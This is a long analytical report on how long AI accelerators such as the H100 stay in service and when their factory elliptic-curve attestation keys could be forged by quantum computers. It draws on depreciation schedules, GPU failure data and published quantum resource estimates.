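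Entries written by hand need checking too. One example in the current edition of OWASP's guide lists ML-KEM-768, which is for agreeing on keys, under the ML-DSA family, which is for signatures. In another, a certificate refers to an algorithm that isn't in the file because the reference ends with two stray letters.

### Mandates, costs and the maturity model

In November 2022, the US government issued memorandum M-23-02, which required civilian agencies to submit an inventory of the quantum-vulnerable cryptography in their most important systems by May 2023 and every year after that until 2035. They also had to estimate the cost of replacing that cryptography. The memorandum's definition, as quoted in OWASP's *Authoritative Guide to CBOM*, covers any "software or hardware implementation" of algorithms that create keys, encrypt connections or handle digital signatures. A GPU's boot ROM checks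 signatures, so it seems to fall under the definition, though an agency compiling its inventory is more likely to think of web servers.

In 2024 the White House estimated that the whole migration would cost about $7.1 billion from 2025 to 2035, excluding national-security systems. This rough estimate covers all kinds of computers, and the share for accelerators is unknown.

Since 2022, the National Security Agency's CNSA 2.0 rules have set dates for the systems that M-23-02 leaves out. Firmware signing on those systems was to support and prefer post-quantum algorithms by 2025 and must use them exclusively by 2030. OWASP gives this as an example of compliance that software could check automatically from a CBOM. For an AI server, the software could check this only if the CBOM included the ROM.

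NIST's migration project, which produced the draft guide SP 1800-38, tested commercial discovery tools in a laboratory. The guide's December 2023 volume on discovery covers searching source code during development, programs and libraries on computers, and network traffic. These are sensible places for an ordinary company to start, but they do not include the inside of a chip.

The Crypto-Agility Maturity Model also requires an inventory at level 1. A system must meet each level before reaching the next, so one without an inventory stays at level 0, the lowest, which is for hard-coded cryptography. *Practical Evaluation of the Crypto-Agility Maturity Model* finds that the model meets five of 17 published criteria for maturity models, partly meets three and fails nine. It also describes a trial in which four researchers independently applied the model's 25 requirements to one internal web server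 and its users' browsers, then discussed their ratings until they agreed.

They concluded that the organisation could meet every requirement up to level 3. On some requirements, such as the one on security, their first ratings had little in common with the final one because the wording was too open to interpretation. They agreed on the inventory requirement from the start, but also found that any system using TLS, the protocol behind secure websites, meets it automatically. A real web server also has a management controller and probably a TPM, and the use of TLS gives no information about either. The test was small, with four people and a deliberately simple system, but it suggests that an organisation could satisfy the model's inventory requirement without looking at its hardware.

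The paper's main criticism is that the model never defines "system", and an accelerator's level depends heavily on that definition. If the system is the driver and its certificates, an H100 might reach level 2 or 3. If it is the chip, the H100 stays at 0 because nobody can update the ROM. A chip that can enrol a post-quantum key would also get a 0, so operators who want to rank their servers would do better to use the repair column in the table above.

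### Which decision each field changes

A CBOM that lists only algorithms would not help an operator decide what to do, because nearly every server in the fleet would show elliptic curves and RSA in the same places. The other fields are included because different values lead to different actions.

| Field | What the operator decides with it |
|---|---|
| Algorithm | Whether to act at all; AES-256 needs nothing |
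| Parameters | What to fix first; a 384-bit curve will probably fall before RSA-3072 |
| Key or certificate | Which CA has to reissue; which public keys a verifier should record now, to catch invented chips later |
| Storage (ROM, fuses or firmware) | Whether to wait for an update, enrol the chip or plan to replace it |
| Purpose | Key exchange before signatures, since someone may already be recording traffic |
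| Owner | Which company to write to, and whose contract to change |
| Location | Which servers to move to work that doesn't need attestation |
| Replaceability | How many spare cards, boards and GPUs to budget for |

OWASP advises treating a certificate with 20 years left before it expires as a greater risk than one with a week left, which makes sense for a website. Software that follows this advice will rank GPU certificates valid until 9999 as the highest risk, and an administrator may then ask Nvidia to replace them with shorter-lived ones. That would not help, because the new certificates would contain the same public keys.

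"Unknown" is also a useful value if the operator follows it up. Nvidia's answers to four questions about the H100 would fill in the most important blanks for all 8,000 GPUs in a thousand-server fleet. A customer who has already paid can't do much if the vendor declines to answer, but one about to order another thousand servers can make the purchase conditional on a completed CBOM that includes the ROM and fuses.

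## How long AI accelerators stay in service

An H100 that cannot enrol a post-quantum key remains a problem until its owner retires it, so a regulator who relies on its attestation would want to know how long it will stay in service. The companies that own most of the chips plan on five or six years, Nvidia's chief executive talks of eight or more, and some investors expect about three. They disagree partly because they are measuring different things.

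### Four ways to measure a chip's life

Suppose a cloud company bought an H100 in January 2024 for $25,000, which is about the average price that Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI computing power, derives from Nvidia's sales figures for that chip generation. The company's accountants spread the price over the chip's *accounting life*, the years in which they expect the company to use it. With an accounting life of six years, they charge about $4,170 a year, and the chip's book value reaches zero at the end of 2029. The accounting life is an estimate made in advance, and nothing happens to the chip when it runs out.

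The chip's *physical life* ends when it breaks and nobody can repair it at a sensible cost.

A chip's *economic life* is harder to define because people use the term in two ways. Investors, according to Fortune (2026), consider a chip obsolete once its revenue no longer covers its yearly depreciation, its running costs and the cost of the capital tied up in it. But such a chip can still be worth running, because the purchase price has already been spent. An H100 draws up to 700 watts, and according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, a data centre draws roughly twice as much power as the chips inside it. At an assumed 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, 1.4 kilowatts around the clock costs just under $1,000 a year, or 11 cents an hour. Staff and space add to this. An owner whose H100 earns more than all these running costs loses money by switching it off, unless more profitable equipment could use the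 same electricity.

A newer chip can often make better use of the electricity that an older one consumes. In Epoch AI's model, one GB300 (a late Blackwell chip) has eight times the capacity of an H200 (an H100 with more memory) for serving AI agents, according to a Russian-language report, *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026). The GB300 uses about twice the power, so it has about four times the capacity per watt. In a building with a fixed power supply, the owner therefore gains by replacing H200s with GB300s, even if the H200s still make money. The H200s can then go to someone who has spare electricity and can't get a GB300.

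That begins the fourth kind, *life in a second owner's hands*, which matters most for governance. The first owners are few and easy to find. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. A government can write to these five companies, and they all have engineers who would notice an enrolment deadline. Someone who buys 200 used H100s through a broker may never hear of the deadline, and Nvidia may not know who the buyer is.

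Owners may also resell chips early, because once a chip's book value reaches zero, the whole sale price is profit. Linda Li, of the hardware recycler Re-Teck, says operators should plan, before installing AI hardware, what will happen to it after they retire it (Vincent, 2026, *AI's GPU Refresh Cycle Is Becoming a Stranded-Capital Problem*). She has a commercial interest in that advice, but it's good advice for regulators too, because only the first owner is certain to be on the vendor's customer list.

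Chips can also disappear from the records without passing through a second-hand market. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that in 2024 and 2025 China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of such exports to China. Epoch AI considers this gap consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips. Most of those chips were probably new, but whoever has them now is at least as hard to reach as the man with the 200 used H100s.

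### What the companies' accounts assume

Accounting lives are the easiest to look up because listed companies have to publish them. Most have grown longer. Accounting Today reports that Microsoft's rose from four years to six in 2022 and Oracle's from four to five in 2023. According to The Stack's *Meta extends server life again*, Meta's rose by six months twice in 2022, and Amazon's rose in early 2024.

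| Company | Life of servers in the accounts | Recent changes |
|---|---|---|
| Alphabet | 6 years | Up from 4 in 2023 |
| Amazon | 5 years for a subset, 6 for the rest | Up from 5 to 6 in 2024; the subset back to 5 in January 2025 |
| CoreWeave (rents out GPUs) | 6 years | Up from 5 in 2023 |
| Meta | 5.5 years for most servers | Up from 4 to 5 during 2022, then to 5.5 in January 2025 |
| Microsoft | 6 years | Up from 4 in 2022 |
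| Oracle | Probably 6 years | Up from 4 to 5 in 2023, and apparently to 6 in 2024 |

Smaller companies have also moved to longer periods. A table by the financial-data firm Hudson Labs shows that the cloud provider DigitalOcean went from five years to six and the security company Zscaler from four to five.

Amazon is the exception. In a filing reproduced in Hudson Labs' *Amazon Server and Networking Equipment Useful Life Changes*, it attributes the shorter useful life to the faster pace of technology, "particularly in the area of artificial intelligence and machine learning". The change reduced its operating income by about $700 million. Meta lengthened its schedule in the same month, which cut its 2025 depreciation by $2.92 billion and added about a dollar to its earnings per share.

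INDmoney's *The $176 Billion AI Accounting Trick*, an investor blog post, presents this as two companies buying identical hardware and reaching opposite conclusions. That is a bit unfair, because Amazon changed the useful life of only part of its equipment, and the two companies ended up six months apart. The schedules also cover ordinary servers and network equipment along with accelerators, so they can't be read as a forecast for the H100.

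### The dispute over six years

Michael Burry, the investor known for betting against American mortgages before 2008, estimated in November 2025 that the big technology companies would understate their depreciation by $176 billion between 2026 and 2028. He put the useful life of their equipment at two or three years. Nvidia had sold about $100 billion of Hopper chips outside China by October 2025. Spreading that cost over three years instead of six raises annual depreciation from about $17 billion to about $33 billion.

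Chris Brightman, of the investment firm Research Affiliates, makes a similar argument in the Fortune article. Railway tracks and steel mills lasted 40 years or more, he writes, but AI hardware actually lasts much less than even the five or six years assumed in the accounts. INDmoney adds that Nvidia brings out a new architecture every 18 to 24 months, each with two to three times the performance of the last. It also cites Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, who said in 2025, when Microsoft's own depreciation schedule was six years, that he didn't want to be stuck with four or five years of depreciation on a single generation.

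Market prices, however, support a longer service life. Mark Zuckerberg said in October 2026 that even an H100 was worth more than it had been a year earlier, because computing power was still scarce, and that Meta would probably keep using its GPUs after writing them off. Using Zuckerberg's figure of $15 billion per gigawatt of data centre, Feeley (2026), in *Millions Watched Zuckerberg Sip A Guinness. Nobody Heard What He Said Next*, calculates that each gigawatt costs Meta $2.7 billion a year over a life of 5.5 years and $3.75 billion a year over four. Patel had made a stronger claim in March 2026, in *Deep dive on the 3 big bottlenecks to scaling AI compute*, that an H100 was worth more than it had been three years earlier.

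Jensen Huang of Nvidia gave the longest estimate. He told the company's GTC conference in Berlin that software updates had raised the working life of its GPUs from about four years to eight or more, according to the Russian news report *Nvidia* (2026). In March 2025 he had joked that once Blackwell chips shipped in volume, nobody would take their predecessor, Hopper, even as a gift. Neither remark is a reliable forecast, because he was selling Blackwell in 2025 and reassuring customers who had bought a lot of it in Berlin.

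Much of the dispute comes from mixing two meanings of economic life. Burry and Brightman ask whether a chip will earn back its price, while Zuckerberg is talking about whether it is worth switching off. Both sides could be right about the same H100. Only the second question matters for attestation, because a chip can sign reports equally well whether or not it made money for its first owner.

If chips become uncompetitive after three years, as the pessimists expect, the governance problem probably gets worse, because companies will sell them sooner and for less, and more of them will spend most of their service lives with second owners.

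### Old chips still at work

Cloud providers announce when they stop renting out a model, and those dates are the best public evidence of how long a first owner finds a chip useful. The withdrawals here come from Zeoli (2026), in *How Long Does a GPU Last?*, and the launch dates are Nvidia's:

| Chip | Nvidia's launch | Withdrawal | Time since launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| K80 | November 2014 | Azure in 2023, Google Cloud in 2024 | About 9 years |
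| P100 | April 2016 | Google Cloud, September 2026 | About 10 years |
| V100 | May 2017 | Azure, September 2025 | About 8 years |

Zeoli gives seven years for the K80 and nine for the P100, presumably because he counts from the day the cloud providers first offered them. The providers kept buying each model for a while after launch, so many of the withdrawn chips were younger than the last column suggests. A data-centre GPU seems to stay with its first owner for six to nine years. According to Zeoli, none of these models was withdrawn because its chips had stopped working.

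Google has made a similar statement about its own accelerators. BGR's *The Reason Why Data Center GPUs Have Such Short Lifespans* cites Amin Vahdat, the company's chief technologist for AI infrastructure, as saying that its seven- and eight-year-old TPUs still run at 100% utilisation. (The same article passes on an anonymous claim that heavily used GPUs last one to three years, which the failure data below contradict.)

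Old chips mostly move from training to *inference*, running a finished model for users. A large training run needs thousands of matching chips that all work at once, whereas inference can use whatever chips are available for smaller models or less urgent work. Demand for inference therefore keeps eight-year-old chips in use, and so far that demand has grown faster than the supply of new chips.

Software support can end while a chip is still in service. Nvidia dropped the V100's architecture from CUDA, its programming toolkit, with version 13.0 in August 2025, eight years after the chip launched. Owners can keep using older versions, but a vendor that has stopped developing for a chip is less likely to write the firmware that would enrol it. If Nvidia treats Hopper, the H100's architecture, the same way, it will drop support around 2030, so any enrolment release should come well before then.

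### Which failures end a chip's life

The failure figures that people quote most come from training logs, and they make the chips look short-lived. While Meta trained its Llama 3 model in 2024, the run stopped unexpectedly 419 times in 54 days on 16,384 H100s. Faulty GPUs caused 148 of the stoppages and faulty GPU memory another 72. Scaled up to a year, those 220 come to

220 / 16,384 × 365 / 54 = 9.1%

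and the result circulates as a 9% annual failure rate. Zeoli points out that Meta counted interrupted jobs, not dead cards. When a row of memory goes bad, the GPU can usually substitute a spare row, and after a restart the job carries on.

The replacement data come from Delta, a supercomputer at the University of Illinois. Its operators ran 448 A100s for 895 days and 608 H100s for 146 days, and physically replaced six cards in that time. The published annual replacement rates, 0.36% for the A100 and 0.82% for the H100, correspond to four A100s and two H100s.

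| Evidence | What it counts | Per 10,000 chips in a year |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 training run (H100) | GPU and memory faults that stopped the job | About 900 faults |
| Delta (A100) | Cards replaced | 36 cards |
| Delta (H100) | Cards replaced | 82 cards |
| Oak Ridge (V100) | Cards that ever had a double-bit memory error | 7 cards |

The memory can detect a double-bit error but not correct it. The last row comes from 27,756 V100s that Oak Ridge National Laboratory ran for five and a half years at over 80% utilisation. It is the best of these sources on long, heavy use, but it covers only one kind of fault.

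By standard statistical methods, two replaced H100s are consistent with a true failure rate anywhere from about 0.1% to 3% a year. Nearly all these chips were also young, and electronics fail more often as solder joints and power components age. But even at 3% a year, 74% of the H100s would still work after ten years, and at 0.82% a year, 92% would. If every one of the Llama 3 faults had destroyed a GPU, that rate would still leave 39% working after ten years.

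These numbers are strong evidence against the anonymous claim in BGR's article. Delta lost four of its A100s in 895 days. If GPUs lasted three years on average, it would have lost a couple of hundred. Delta's users may run their chips less heavily than an AI company would, but this is not true of Oak Ridge's users.

A defective part across a whole batch is a more serious risk. Oak Ridge's earlier machine, Titan, lost thousands of GPUs because a type of resistor in them corroded, which averages from other machines would not have predicted.

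Repairs explain most of the difference between the rows. *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems* (Cui, 2025) studied two and a half years of errors on Delta. The most vulnerable part of the GPU was the GPU System Processor, which runs the chip's management firmware, and the memory was more than 30 times as reliable as the rest of the hardware. A large system would need 5 to 20% spare capacity to work around GPUs that are temporarily unavailable. A regulator who sends challenges to 10,000 chips should therefore expect some compliant chips not to reply each time, because a chip whose management processor has hung can't respond until someone resets it.

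Larger fleets show the same pattern. *ReviveMoE* (2026), a paper on recovering from hardware faults, cites an IBM report that 2 to 5% of its AI hardware failed each month and that much of it had to go back to the vendor for repair. If that is a rate per server, a fleet of 1,250 eight-GPU servers has 300 to 750 failures a year. Almost none of those servers leaves service for good, because otherwise IBM would have had to buy a new fleet every few years. The paper also notes that failures took up 56% of the training time for Meta's OPT-175B, an earlier model. *Adaptive Fault Injection Planning for Multi-Layer Self-Healing AI Infrastructure* (2026) describes another study, which covered two clusters over 11 months and more than 150 million GPU hours, equivalent to nearly 19,000 GPUs running continuously. Researchers use such data to predict and shorten interruptions, so the logs contain little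 information about what finally happens to a chip.

A card that has been replaced may still be repairable. If the fault is in a voltage regulator, a repair shop can fix the board, and the GPU keeps its fused identity key. Workshops in Shenzhen were repairing banned H100s and A100s by 2025. At the Delta rate, about 33,000 of the roughly four million Hopper GPUs that Nvidia sold outside China would leave service each year, and some of those will be used again by a new owner.

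### How fast new chips outweigh old ones

Most of the chips in service now could still be running in the early 2030s, but they will provide a smaller share of total computing power if enough new ones are added. Epoch AI counts computing power in *H100-equivalents*, dividing each chip's peak number of 8-bit operations per second by that of an H100. It estimates that manufacturers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, of which 16 million were running. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that the total grew 2.6-fold in the year to mid-2026. At that rate it will reach roughly 50 million by the end of 2026, though most of Epoch AI's estimates could be off by a factor of about 1.5 either way. Epoch AI doesn't subtract retired chips because it considers them a small part of a fast-growing total.

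The total will probably keep growing quickly for a while. The computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from sixfold in 2023. Understanding AI's *19 charts that explain the state of AI* (2026) puts the capital spending of five large technology companies at $230 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up 118% in a year, and analysts expect well over $1 trillion in 2027. According to ITPro's *‘Now, compute is revenue’*, Nvidia expects its revenue to grow by 70% in its 2028 financial year, which starts in early 2027, and says that only supply limits its growth. If each dollar also buys 40% more computing power, new sales measured in computing power would be about 2.4 times as large as the year before.

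If the total grows by a factor g each year and nobody retires anything, the chips of a given date make up

share = 1 / gⁿ

of the total n years later. The table applies this to the stock at the end of 2026, and also to the stock at the end of 2028.

| Growth of total computing power | 2026 stock in 2030 | 2026 stock in 2035 | 2028 stock in 2030 | 2028 stock in 2035 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5× a year throughout | 2.6% | 0.03% | 16% | 0.2% |
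| Slowing: 2.5×, 2×, 1.7× and 1.5× in 2027 to 2030, then 1.3× a year | 8% | 2% | 39% | 11% |
| 1.7× a year | 12% | 0.8% | 35% | 2% |
| 1.42× a year | 24% | 4% | 49% | 9% |
| 1.2× a year | 48% | 19% | 69% | 28% |

Retirements lower these shares. If half of the old chips are gone by 2035, the small percentages in the table roughly halve.

The growth in the first row can't continue until 2035, because it would require about 200 billion H100-equivalents. Even if each drew a tenth of an H100's power, together they would use around four times the electricity the world now generates. The row in which growth slows is a guess, but a more believable one.

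The fourth row uses a forecast for China by the research firm IDC and the server maker Inspur, reported in Global Times' *China’s intelligent computing power projected to soar 87.9% in 2026*. They estimate that the country's AI computing power will grow about 42% a year, from 2,576.5 exaflops in 2026 to 10,524.3 in 2030. The 2026 stock would then make up nearly a quarter of the Chinese total in 2030. Old chips remain a large share of computing power longest where new ones are hard to get, and used or smuggled H100s also sell for a good price there.

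For some work, older chips' share of total capacity falls faster. Epoch AI estimates that capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold in the year to mid-2026, so the chips sold by mid-2025 made up 22% of that capacity a year later, compared with 38% of capacity measured in raw operations. The unusually large improvement from Hopper to Blackwell accounts for part of this growth. The next improvement, from the GB300 to Rubin, is about 2.2-fold per GPU by the same measure.

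The number of AI chips, each with its own key, is growing more slowly than their combined computing power. Satariano, Mozur and colleagues, in *The impending, inescapable deluge of artificial intelligence*, project that 20 million AI chips will become about 200 million by the end of 2028. They base this on Epoch AI's nine-month doubling time, which is for computing power. Broadcom, which makes Google's TPUs, shipped about 65% more of them in the third quarter of 2026 than in the second, while their combined power doubled. Forecasts of the number of identities to enrol or revoke should therefore be well below 200 million.

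Whether dilution helps depends on the rule the attestation is meant to support. If a regulator wants to know who could train the largest model in 2035, older chips with 2% of the world's computing power hardly matter. If the regulator is worried about any cluster above a fixed size, dilution doesn't help, because 10,000 H100s will do as many operations a day in 2035 as they did in 2023. Better algorithms will probably let them do more with those operations.

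Dilution also helps only if the new chips have identity keys that a quantum computer can't break. Blackwell doesn't have them, and as far as anyone outside Nvidia can tell, neither does Rubin. This is why the table has columns for 2028. If the first accelerators with post-quantum identity keys ship at the start of 2029, the vulnerable stock will include everything sold until then, and in the slowing scenario it will still account for 39% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2030. If they had shipped at the start of 2027 instead, that share would be 8%.

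## When attestation on today's chips stops being reliable

Many of the H100s in service now will probably still be running in the early 2030s, with the identity keys Nvidia gave them at the factory. Whether anyone can still trust their attestation depends on when somebody builds a quantum computer large enough to compute private keys. Nobody knows when that will happen, but in 2026 three research teams published estimates of how large the machine has to be, which reduce the uncertainty.

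### Mosca's inequality for chips

Michele Mosca, a mathematician at the University of Waterloo, proposed a simple test for whether an organisation has left it too late to replace its cryptography. It has a problem if

x + y > z

where x is the number of years its data must stay secret, y is the number of years it needs to install new cryptography, and z is the number of years until a quantum computer breaks the old. A hospital that needs three years to switch will encrypt its last vulnerable record three years from now. If that record must stay secret for 20 years, the old cryptography has to hold for 23.

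An attestation report only has to be unforgeable when somebody checks it, so x needs a different meaning for chips. Let x be the number of years a chip stays in service after its sale, y the number of years until the vendor sells its last chip with a vulnerable identity key, and z the number of years until the break date. Suppose the first accelerators with post-quantum identity keys ship at the start of 2029, about two years from now, and the last vulnerable ones stay in service for eight years. Then x + y = 10, and vulnerable chips remain in service until about the end of 2036. A break in 2032 would come more than four years before the last of them are retired.

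For a chip already sold, y is zero and x is its remaining life. For a chip that can enrol a post-quantum key, x drops out, because only the enrolment has to finish before the break. If the vendor needs two years to write and test the firmware and the owners need another two to install it, enrolment will finish too late if z is less than four years.

Mosca's inequality gives a yes or a no, as if every chip retired on the same day. To find out how many chips are exposed, one needs a *survival function* S(a), the share of chips still in use a years after shipment. If N(s) is the number of vulnerable chips shipped in year s, the number in use at a break date T is

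exposed(T) = sum over s of N(s) × S(T − s)

### Three estimates for a 256-bit curve

A quantum computer works on *qubits*, which are much more error-prone than ordinary bits, so engineers combine many *physical qubits* into one reliable *logical qubit*. The number of logical qubits that Shor's algorithm needs depends on the key, and the number of physical qubits also depends on the hardware. The running time depends mostly on the number of *Toffoli gates*, operations that flip one qubit if two others are both 1.

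All three estimates are for secp256k1, the 256-bit curve that Bitcoin uses.

| Estimate | Type of machine | Physical qubits | Time for one key | Main assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google, March 2026 | Superconducting | Under 500,000 | 18 to 23 minutes | One error per 1,000 operations; each qubit connects only to its four neighbours |
| Alice & Bob, October 2026 | Superconducting "cat" qubits | 29,588 | 61.8 minutes | One phase-flip per 2,000 operations; no bit-flips at all |
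| IonQ, September 2026 | Trapped ions | 19,397 | 25.7 days per attempt | IonQ's own planned design, which nobody has built at this size |

Google's figures come from *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities* (Babbush, Zalcman and colleagues, 2026). The machine needs 1,200 logical qubits and 90 million Toffoli gates, or 1,450 logical qubits and 70 million gates. At the assumed 15 microseconds per gate, 70 million gates take about 18 minutes. The hardware assumptions are the most conservative of the three because the machine is a much larger version of chips Google has already built.

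The team withheld its circuits to avoid helping attackers, but published a zero-knowledge proof that lets others confirm a circuit of the stated size exists without seeing it. The secrecy didn't achieve much, because in June *Optimized Point Addition Circuits for Elliptic Curve Discrete Logarithms* (Schrottenloher, 2026) presented circuits, with code, that use about 1.5% more qubits and 6.5 to 10% fewer gates than the team's. Google's estimate is therefore well supported on the algorithm, and the remaining doubt is about the hardware.

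The estimate by the French company Alice & Bob depends on a much bolder assumption. Qubits suffer bit-flips, which turn a 0 into a 1 or the reverse, and phase-flips, which have no counterpart in ordinary computers. Cat qubits suppress bit-flips physically, so their error correction only has to deal with phase-flips and uses far fewer qubits. Pappalardo, Goudarzi and colleagues (2026), in *Shor's algorithm compiled on cat qubits*, calculate how rare bit-flips have to be if they may spoil at most one run in ten:

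bit-flip time ≥ qubits × running time / (2 × 0.1)

For 29,588 qubits and one hour, the required bit-flip time is 16.9 years. The best times so far for cat qubits under full quantum control are 15 to 22 seconds, measured on single qubits, which is more than 20 million times too short. Pappalardo and colleagues acknowledge that it may not be possible to close this gap. For RSA-2048, they estimate that an extra layer of error correction would cut the required bit-flip time to about an hour but double the number of qubits. The same doubling would bring the elliptic-curve machine to about 60,000 qubits. However, they reused parts designed for RSA and call their elliptic-curve figures rough upper bounds.

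IonQ announced its estimate in a press release that also promotes its machines. The estimated time is 26 days because trapped-ion machines are slow. Speed matters for Bitcoin because some thefts work only if the attacker finds the key within minutes. Babbush and colleagues therefore distinguish fast machines from slow ones and advise cryptocurrency users to prepare for either. An accelerator's owner is no safer if the first machine is slow, because the chip's key is permanent.

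### Scaling to P-384 and RSA-3072

The H100's identity key uses a 384-bit curve, presumably P-384, and its documented firmware check uses RSA-3072. None of the three estimates covers either key, but other papers give parts of the calculation.

Luo, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Space-Efficient Quantum Algorithm for Elliptic Curve Discrete Logarithms with Resource Estimation*, estimate that the algorithm needs 1,333 logical qubits for a 256-bit curve and 1,973 for a 384-bit curve, 48% more. The number of gates grows faster. Schrottenloher's circuit performs 28 point additions for a 256-bit key, and the same method needs about 44 for a 384-bit key. Each addition also takes about (384/256)² = 2.25 times as many gates, so the total rises about 3.4-fold.

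The choice of curve accounts for another factor of about 1.5. The prime behind secp256k1 is very close to a power of two, which simplifies the arithmetic. A circuit that works for any prime, including those of the American standard curves, takes 84 million gates, while one specialised for secp256k1 takes 58 million. P-384's prime also has a special form, so a circuit written for it could probably achieve part of the same reduction.

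| Key | Logical qubits | Toffoli gates | Time on a Google-style machine | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| secp256k1 | 1,200 to 1,450 | 70 to 90 million | 18 to 23 minutes | Babbush and colleagues |
| P-256 | About 1,200 to 1,460 | 84 to 106 million | 21 to 27 minutes | Schrottenloher's gate counts; time calculated |
| P-384 | About 1,800 to 2,200 | 290 to 370 million | 70 to 90 minutes | Scaled from Schrottenloher |
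| RSA-2048 | 1,399 | 6.5 billion | Under a week | Gidney |
| RSA-3072 | 2,043 | 19 billion | Under three weeks | Gidney's gate counts; time scaled |

The RSA rows rely on *How to factor 2048 bit RSA integers with less than a million noisy qubits* (Gidney, 2025). Breaking an RSA-3072 key takes 50 to 65 times as many gates as breaking a P-384 key, but not many more logical qubits. A machine big enough for P-384 is therefore nearly big enough for RSA-3072 and mainly needs to run longer. The H100's firmware check may outlast its identity key by only a year or two.

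Scaling up the three designs for breaking 256-bit curves gives rough estimates for P-384. Google's design would need roughly 750,000 to 800,000 physical qubits, if the count grows with the number of logical qubits plus a little extra error correction. The cat-qubit design would need about 45,000 physical qubits and five hours, and the required bit-flip time would rise from 17 years to more than 120. IonQ's design would need about 29,000 physical qubits and four months.

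In servers with Intel processors, the processor's attestation is weaker than the GPU's, because Intel's attestation keys use a 256-bit curve. The first quantum computer able to break Bitcoin keys can also forge the processor's attestation report, even if the GPU's key is still safe.

### How far away the machines are

Existing quantum computers are far smaller. *Resource Estimation for Fault-Tolerant Quantum Programs* (2026) cites a *Nature* paper from the same year that describes a trapped-ion computer with 98 qubits. IonQ's design needs about 200 times as many. Google's Willow chip, announced in December 2024, has 105 qubits, and Google's estimate allows for almost 5,000 times that number.

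Estimates of the quantum computation needed to break 256-bit elliptic-curve keys have also been falling. *Building Shor's Algorithm in Lean* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a computer-checked proof of an older attack on P-256, gives 126 billion Toffoli gates for a circuit from 2017. Schrottenloher's circuit, which works for any prime, needs 1/1,500 as many gates and fewer logical qubits. For secp256k1, the Toffoli count fell from 70 million in Google's March estimate to 39 million in IonQ's September estimate, and *How Small Can a Single Shor Run Be?* (November 2026) cites circuits with 25 to 28 million.

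Hardware designs have improved at the same time. *Fault-Tolerant Quantum Computing with Trapped Ions* (2026), which describes the design behind IonQ's estimate, cites a 2023 design that would need 126,133 cat qubits and nine hours to break a 256-bit elliptic curve. It also cites a 2026 paper whose title claims that Shor's algorithm is possible with as few as 10,000 atomic qubits. Babbush and colleagues note that estimates can't fall indefinitely, but they think those for elliptic curves may have further to fall than those for RSA, which researchers have studied for longer.

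Forecasts of the break date differ by a decade or more. IonQ expects to build a 10,000-qubit machine in 2027 and machines of the size in its estimate around 2028. Its chief executive says the expected date has moved from the 2030s to the 2020s. IonQ sells both quantum computers and protection against them, so it has two reasons to name an early date. a16z crypto, at the other end of the range, doubts such timelines but has invested in the currencies at risk.

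Mosca helps run a yearly expert survey for the Global Risk Institute, a Canadian research body. In the 2024 edition, 32 specialists put the average chance of a machine that breaks RSA-2048 within ten years at 19% to 34%, depending on whether their answers are read cautiously or generously. The survey predates all the estimates in the first table, and the same people might answer differently now.

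NIST and the NSA set their deadlines by when they want the old algorithms gone, given how slowly governments buy equipment. The dates are sometimes quoted as forecasts of when quantum computers will break those algorithms, but they aren't. NIST's draft transition plan of November 2024 would disallow RSA and elliptic-curve signatures after 2035. It would start to discourage weaker keys such as RSA-2048 after 2030, but that earlier date doesn't cover P-256, P-384 or RSA-3072. The NSA's CNSA 2.0 rules set a 2030 date for firmware signing, require new purchases for national-security systems to comply from January 2027, and require the whole transition to finish by 2035.

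### How many chips would still be in use

A worked example shows how much depends on the break date and how much on the chips. It makes six assumptions:

1. *Break date.* Somebody can break P-384 in 2029, 2032 or 2035. The first is close to IonQ's roadmap, and the last is the official end date.
2. *Service life.* Half the chips of any year are out of use after 5 years (short), 8 years (middle) or 12 years (long). Use by second and third owners counts. The middle value is close to how long cloud providers have kept earlier models, and the long one supposes a busy second-hand market.
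3. *Shape of the curve.* S(a) = 2^(−(a/h)³), where h is the age at which half are gone. Few chips then retire early, and most retire around age h.
4. *Age.* A chip's age is the break year minus the shipment year.
5. *Vulnerability.* Every chip shipped through 2027 has an elliptic-curve identity key, and none has enrolled a post-quantum one. For Rubin chips the first part is likely but unconfirmed.
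6. *Shipments.* The number of chips shipped grows by 60% a year. This is a guess, and it affects only the last row.

Each cell gives the percentage still in use under a short, middle and long service life.

| Shipped in | Break in 2029 | Break in 2032 | Break in 2035 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 30 / 75 / 92 | 2 / 37 / 75 | 0 / 10 / 50 |
| 2024 | 50 / 84 / 95 | 6 / 50 / 81 | 0 / 16 / 59 |
| 2025 | 70 / 92 / 97 | 15 / 63 / 87 | 0 / 26 / 67 |
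| 2026 | 86 / 96 / 99 | 30 / 75 / 92 | 2 / 37 / 75 |
| 2027 | 96 / 99 / 100 | 50 / 84 / 95 | 6 / 50 / 81 |
| All five years | 80 / 94 / 98 | 32 / 72 / 90 | 3 / 37 / 73 |

If quantum computers first break the chips' keys in 2029, at least 80% of the chips will still be running under any of the service lives considered. If the break comes in 2035, that share ranges from 3% to 73%, depending on service life. People who disagree about whether old chips are a problem may therefore be disagreeing about how long the second-hand market will keep them in use, rather than about quantum computers.

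The latest shipments have the largest effect on the share of chips still in use in 2035. Under assumption 6, chips from 2027 make up 41% of the five-year total. If vendors also sell vulnerable chips through 2028, the share still in use in 2035 rises from 37% to 47%, assuming a middle service life.

If service life is short, the small numbers for 2035 are sensitive to assumption 3. Using a square instead of the cube would spread retirements over more years, leaving 17% of the 2027 chips in use in 2035 rather than 6%.

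### Why attestation has no single expiry date

The table gives a single break date for each column, but the actual date depends on the attacker. A government with its own quantum programme could have a working quantum computer years before anyone sells access to one. A smuggler has to wait until he can rent one or buy a key that someone else has computed. Attestation therefore stops being reliable first for rival states that have agreed to check each other's chips. A customs authority looking for smuggled GPUs may be able to rely on it for several more years.

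Those extra years aren't guaranteed, because a government that had computed a vendor's CA key could pass it to a friendly company. A private key on a 384-bit curve is 48 bytes long, short enough to send in a text message.

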